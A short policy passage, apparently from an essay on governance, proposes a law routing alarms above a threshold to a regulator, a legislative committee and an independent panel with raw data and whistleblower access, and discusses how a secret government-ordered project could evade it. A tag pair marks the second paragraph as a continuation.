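For disputes inside a country, the most useful protection is a law that leaves the first steps to people with no stake in the outcome. The law could require a regulator to open an inquiry after any alarm above the threshold, tell a legislative committee within a few days, and give the raw data to a standing panel. Whistleblowers would need a way to reach that panel without going through the agency they were accusing. A president could still refuse to impose a penalty, but the panel's estimate would be on record.

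The law would be much weaker against a secret project that the head of government had ordered. Officials could classify the data and keep the panel out, and a loyal majority in the legislature might let them. In that case, a foreign government with inspection rights might be the only body able to insist on an answer. Domestic opponents of the project could use that government's findings, but they would risk being called agents of a foreign power, so they would need to be able to check the raw data themselves.
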